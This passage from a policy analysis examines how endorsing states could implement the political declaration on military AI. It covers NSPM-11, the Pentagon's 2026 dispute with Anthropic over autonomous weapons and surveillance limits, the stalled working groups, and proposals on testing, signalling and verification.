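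The main new policy is *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11), the June 2026 order that replaced Biden's memorandum, called for a new version of Directive 3000.09 and directed agencies to adopt AI faster. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, where he and Horowitz assess the order separately, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, explains that under Biden a civilian standards body tested advanced models with the companies' voluntary cooperation, and the government pressed for shared international norms. Under NSPM-11, the security agencies do the testing themselves and write the requirements into contracts. A system must be reliable, work in unexpected conditions, follow the commander's intent and remain controllable when it drifts.

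Those requirements are close to what the declaration says about testing and about deactivating systems that behave in unintended ways. Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" in the memorandum, particularly in how it makes commanders responsible for appropriate use. His judgment carries some weight because he served in the Biden Pentagon and is openly critical of the current White House. The international side has largely gone. The Biden administration wrote its rules partly for other governments to copy, while NSPM-11 deals mainly with agencies and their suppliers.

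It also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their products, and bars any company from disabling or materially changing a system in service without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz both connect these provisions to a dispute that had begun months earlier.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was the first AI developer to be approved for classified American military networks. The Pentagon wanted to use its models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said military AI should operate "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications".

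On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to open the company's technology to unrestricted military use. *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech* (Klepper, O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) cites a person familiar with the meeting who described three threats tied to the deadline. The Pentagon could cancel Anthropic's contract, worth up to $200 million, declare the company a supply chain risk (a label for suppliers that endanger national security), or invoke the Defense Production Act to gain more authority over its products.

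Amodei refused two days later. In a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said that current systems are too unreliable to power robotic weapons without endangering troops and civilians, and that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and turned to other vendors. The company had sued by March 9, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic sues Trump administration seeking to undo supply chain risk designation* (2026).

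As the dispute unfolded, Daniels told Klepper and colleagues that Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to accept the Pentagon's policy on lawful uses, so Anthropic had little bargaining power and "risks losing influence in the department's push to adopt AI". He added that "the use of AI in military contexts is already a reality", as he had said in 2024. Atlantic Council's *Daniels quoted in CNN article on the Anthropic safety saga* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that a large near-term consequence for Anthropic was the loss of trust among clients and potential customers. He also discussed autonomous weapons on the BBC, according to CSET's *Anthropic boss rejects Pentagon demand to drop AI safeguards* (2026), and the dispute on the American channel NewsNation.

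In the quoted remarks, Daniels discusses the company's position. He doesn't take a side on the two limits or connect the dispute to the declaration. His forecast about bargaining power held up in the short run, since the Pentagon found other suppliers. Nguyen describes the longer run differently. The government runs on AI that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from", so the companies have considerable leverage as a group, even if any one of them has little.

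The Pentagon did not breach the declaration by insisting that contracts let it use companies' AI for all lawful purposes, because the declaration permits autonomous weapons and gives companies no say over how armed forces use what they buy. The demand is in tension with the measure that each system should have explicit, well-defined uses. The Pentagon could still meet that measure, since a contract can allow more uses than those for which a military eventually tests and deploys a model, but a foreign government would have to trust that it was doing so.

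### How much of the signal is left?

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner argued in *Decoding Intentions* that a commitment is more credible when a government and its companies send matching messages. In 2026 the messages publicly conflicted when the Pentagon penalized Anthropic, one of its suppliers, for refusing to help build fully autonomous weapons. Foreign officials would probably remember that longer than the wording of a testing standard. On the same theory, Anthropic's limits became more informative once it lost government business by keeping them, though a company may also expect a reputation for caution to attract other customers.

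The UN votes weaken the earlier signal more than the Anthropic dispute does. The United States voted in opposite ways on similar resolutions in 2024 and 2025. Patell and Guest had warned that the people who make a promise may be replaced, and this happened within a year of Daniels's comment. The two votes are not perfectly comparable because the later resolution added the three-day meeting, but the US explanation of its vote objected to the direction of the whole process.

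The declaration was supposed to make governments keep their commitments by making it embarrassing to back away. So far, the United States seems to have faced little embarrassment. In A Coruña, strained relations with the United States made some countries reluctant to sign any joint agreement, but that did little to punish it. This evidence is limited because the United States has drifted away from the declaration without openly breaking it, and governments may react more sharply to a clear breach.

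A rival could still find some reassurance in NSPM-11. Nguyen says it includes standardized validation methods and a dedicated test range, which would be a sunk cost. But spending on testing mainly shows that a military wants weapons that work, which would reassure an adversary worried about accidents but not one worried about American power.

Nguyen wants Congress to write the revised weapons rules and the new accountability measures into law, which he says would turn "a posture into a clear, credible commitment". A president could not then cancel them with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's memorandum. Horowitz also wants Congress involved but is less confident that legislation would be enough. He thinks the memorandum's main weakness is the gap between its words and what people believe officials will do, and he reports growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel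 bound by rules Congress sets.

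## How could endorsing states put the declaration into practice?

Endorsing states began working together on the declaration in March 2024 and appear to have stopped after the Trump administration took office in January 2025. They had agreed on a sensible way to divide the work, but researchers outside government have published much of the advice on how to do it.

### The plenary and its working groups

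The first plenary took place on March 19 and 20, 2024, at the University of Maryland. The university's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* reports that 161 representatives from 60 countries took part, some of them online. According to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), 46 of those countries, including the United States, had endorsed the declaration, and the other 14 came as observers. The other eight endorsing states did not attend.

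The agenda drew heavily on the Pentagon's own practice. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the chief architect of its Responsible AI Toolkit, showed delegates how the online guide works. Madeline Mortelmans, then an acting assistant secretary of defense, told Breaking Defense that the declaration should be "not just a piece of paper". She also said Washington did not want to impose its standards on others and could learn from them, for example from Ukraine's wartime experience.

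Delegates formed three working groups:

- **Assurance**, under the United States and Bahrain, took the measures on defined uses, testing and safeguards.
- **Accountability**, under Canada and Portugal, took training, auditable documentation and the care that personnel should exercise.
- **Oversight**, under Austria alone, took legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias.

Together the groups covered every measure except the general one on adopting the principles. Austria also sponsors the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, so its role suggests that a government can press for stricter rules on those weapons and still find the declaration useful.

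Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describe the groups' task as holding technical exchanges, sharing good practice and developing technical standards. The groups were also supposed to prepare for a second plenary in 2025, but there is no record that it took place. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* states that the process "stopped" with the change of administration. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in the next yearbook's chapter of the same title, review the military AI diplomacy of 2025 without mentioning a meeting of endorsing states. Because the groups worked privately, some officials may have stayed in touch without any public record.

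### What Daniels and his co-authors recommend

An endorsing state could draw on *Decoding Intentions*, the study by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, for examples of the four cost mechanisms. These include more interpretable AI models and public commitments to testing. The study came out five months before the plenary and was not a plan for carrying out the declaration. Its most direct advice, in CSET's summary, is to include signals in scenario planning and in tabletop exercises with allies and competitors.

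A tabletop exercise on the declaration might start with a naval drone that fires on the wrong ship after a software update. The team playing the drone's owner would decide which test records to release, and the other team would say whether those records convinced it that the attack was an accident. If they did not, the owner would learn before a real crisis that it needed better evidence.

### An illustration: testing a drone throughout its life

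In another invented example, an endorsing state buys a drone whose software picks out military vehicles in video. To carry out the declaration's measure on testing, the state would have to retest the drone whenever the software changes, or if the army bought it for the desert and then sends it to a city. The state could signal that it is serious in four ways.

| Mechanism | What the state does | What outsiders can see | What secrecy hides |
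|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | announces that no drone will fly with new software before passing a new test | the announcement, and perhaps a later breach | the pass mark and the results |
| Sunk costs | builds a test range with decoy tanks, civilian cars and jamming equipment | the budget and, from satellites, the range | which systems the army tests there, and how they perform |
| Installment costs | pays a permanent team to retest the drones every year, with foreign observers at some tests | yearly spending, and whether the visits continue | failures in the tests that observers do not attend |
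| Reducible costs | pays extra for software that records why it classed a vehicle as military, which makes later tests cheaper | the purchase, if the contract is public | the records, and whether anybody reads them |

The test range is the easiest of these measures to see, but it is weak evidence that a state cares about protecting civilians, because an army that didn't care would want one too. Annual tests with foreign observers are better evidence. A new government could end them, but other states would notice that they were no longer invited.

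As an example of a reducible cost, suppose the recording software costs $10 million and cuts the cost of each year's tests from $4 million to $2 million. Over five years, a state that keeps testing pays $20 million with or without the software, so it recovers the software's full cost. A state that buys the software and then skips the tests still pays $10 million. Breaking its promise therefore saves it $10 million, compared with $20 million if it had not bought the software.

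The purchase halves the temptation to cheat, but no purchase of this kind could make a state lose money by cheating, because a state cannot save more on tests than the tests would have cost. The rest of the motive not to cheat has to come from the army's own interest in drones that work.

The United States has made its weapon review procedure public, but a foreign official could study it and still not know whether the Pentagon had ever used it. In January 2024 Michael Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, described the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 as "a huge bureaucratic lift" that showed how seriously the department took safety. DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* reports that he did not comment on whether any specific weapon had gone through them.

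In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, Sweijs and Romansky (2024) think secrecy need not rule out verification. They point to a project in which Norway and the United Kingdom practiced verifying the dismantlement of a mock-up nuclear weapon. Before opening real drone programs to inspection, two endorsing states could run a similar exercise on an invented one to learn what inspectors need to see. Software would be harder to verify than a warhead, though, because its owner can change it after the inspectors leave.

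### Proposals from other researchers

In her 2024 essay, Kahn treats the declaration as a confidence-building measure, an arrangement that reduces the risk of war by giving states more information about one another. She argues that such measures worked in the Cold War because there were several. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and the 1975 rules on announcing large troop movements, for example, dealt with different sources of misunderstanding. She therefore wants endorsing states to keep meeting, find a way to measure progress, and add separate agreements on particular uses of AI. She also recommends unofficial "Track II" talks, in which technologists and other experts would work out how best to evaluate machine learning.

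One such dialogue produced *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a white paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. American, Indian, European and Chinese experts spent nearly two years on the paper, which is about testing weapons and related systems that rely heavily on AI. It does not bind any government, but it shows that Chinese specialists have worked in detail on one of the declaration's main subjects even though China has refused to endorse the declaration. Of all these efforts, this one comes closest to the dialogues with competitors that Imbrie, Daniels and Toner recommend, although they wanted the two sides to discuss signals as well as testing.

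*To Compete with China on Military AI, U.S. Should Set the Standards* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, urges the Trump administration to continue its predecessor's work on norms, partly to gain an advantage over Beijing. The full article, in Breaking Defense (2025), suggests that the United States work with Japan, South Korea, Australia and NATO on common technical standards, good testing practice and matching policies on AI in weapons. It also suggests that Washington loosen rules that stop it from sharing technology with close allies, and that the State Department build on the declaration.

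This would help small allied armies, which could reuse test methods that others had paid to develop. It would do less to reassure China, which has little reason to see standards as a sign of restraint when Washington promotes them as a way to compete with it. The administration has shown little interest so far. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle.

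The Dutch government set up the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), whose scope extends beyond American allies. Horowitz was one of its seventeen commissioners. The commission's *Responsible by Design* (2025) argues that developers should build in legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stage and maintain it throughout a system's life. In the drone example, the army would include the test for telling civilian cars from military vehicles in the first specification, when a failure would still be easy to fix.

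RSIS lists the commission's five core recommendations:

- base responsible development and use on ethical principles and international law
- adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life
- conclude a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons
- set up a permanent dialogue
- create a central network of experts to help states build capacity

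The 2026 REAIM summit took up only the first two. RSIS thinks states were wary of the cost of sustaining new international bodies. The dialogue and the network would have replaced much of what was lost when the declaration's working groups stopped.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) asked governments what they wanted. Its researcher Yasmin Afina attended five regional consultations in 2025, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, some of them partly online. Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that participants wanted practical tools and guidance for the whole life of a system. Many states had already written or revised national strategies, and some could describe good practice in procurement and legal review.

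Each consultation included a tabletop exercise with a fictional scenario. Participants set priorities for assurance (the evidence a buyer should demand that a system works as intended) for electronic warfare systems, swarms of surveillance drones, and software that supports commanders' decisions. They also discussed how to respond to an incident and keep a crisis from growing. Afina concludes that user interfaces, purchasing rules and documentation affect accountability in practice, as does the design of the system. Industry and civil society also took part, so the results do not reflect only governments' views.

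Participants in UNIDIR's exercise worked on how to buy and manage AI, while Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET want officials to use exercises to find out how an ally or a rival would interpret a signal. A state could combine the two by asking participants which assurance records they would show to a foreign government after an accident.

All these proposals call for states to learn from one another's methods, but they differ on which states to include. CNAS begins with allies, while Kahn values the declaration's wide range of endorsing states and mentions Malawi as well as Singapore. Many of the governments that Afina heard from preferred to hold talks between states at the UN. On nuclear weapons, the commission wants a binding agreement, while Kahn suggested a separate commitment among nuclear powers and thought it "could be an easy win". Kahn's view looks optimistic given how the nuclear-armed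 states voted at the UN in 2025.

The testing work is the best place for an endorsing state to begin now, because it does not depend on a treaty or on American leadership.

### Obstacles

Many armed forces lack the engineers to test AI and the lawyers to review it. Afina found that unequal access to expertise, data and infrastructure affects which policies states think they can adopt. Participation at the UN is consistent with this. Bruun and colleagues note that 31 states sent the secretary-general their views on military AI in 2025, compared with 73 on autonomous weapons a year earlier, and suggest that governments have less developed positions on military AI, the broader subject. Neighboring states could share a test center or a team of engineers. Legal review is harder to share, because states have joined different treaties and each remains responsible for its own attacks.

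A state that buys its drones abroad may never see the data the supplier used to train them. In their foreword to the GC REAIM report, the Dutch foreign and defense ministers warn that AI can become a weakness when its training data do not match the conditions where it is used, so the buyer cannot rely entirely on the supplier's tests. It could insist on a contract granting access to the test records, advance notice of every update and the right to run its own trials. A small army may not have the bargaining power to get these terms alone, but several might if they buy together.

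No army will publish its test results in full. Close allies can exchange some classified results under existing secrecy agreements, which is a practical reason to start with allies, as CNAS proposes. For everyone else, a state could publish how often it tests, who approves the results, and how many systems it has delayed or rejected. The number delayed or rejected would be especially useful because it would show that bad results have consequences.

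Endorsing states have no duty to report what they have done and promised only to release "appropriate information" about it. Some have made general statements elsewhere, as Canada did when it told the UN that it recognizes the need for accountability and reliability from a system's first design to its decommissioning. To measure progress, as Kahn wants, every endorsing state would have to answer the same questions regularly, and somebody would have to collect the answers. Horowitz and Kahn would give REAIM some of the declaration's practical work, but nobody had announced another REAIM summit when the 2026 one ended.

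Without such reports, governments can engage in what Sweijs and Romansky call "norm signalling", which means professing a norm for reputation or access without changing what they do. Governments that have paid for years of careful testing then get little credit for it.
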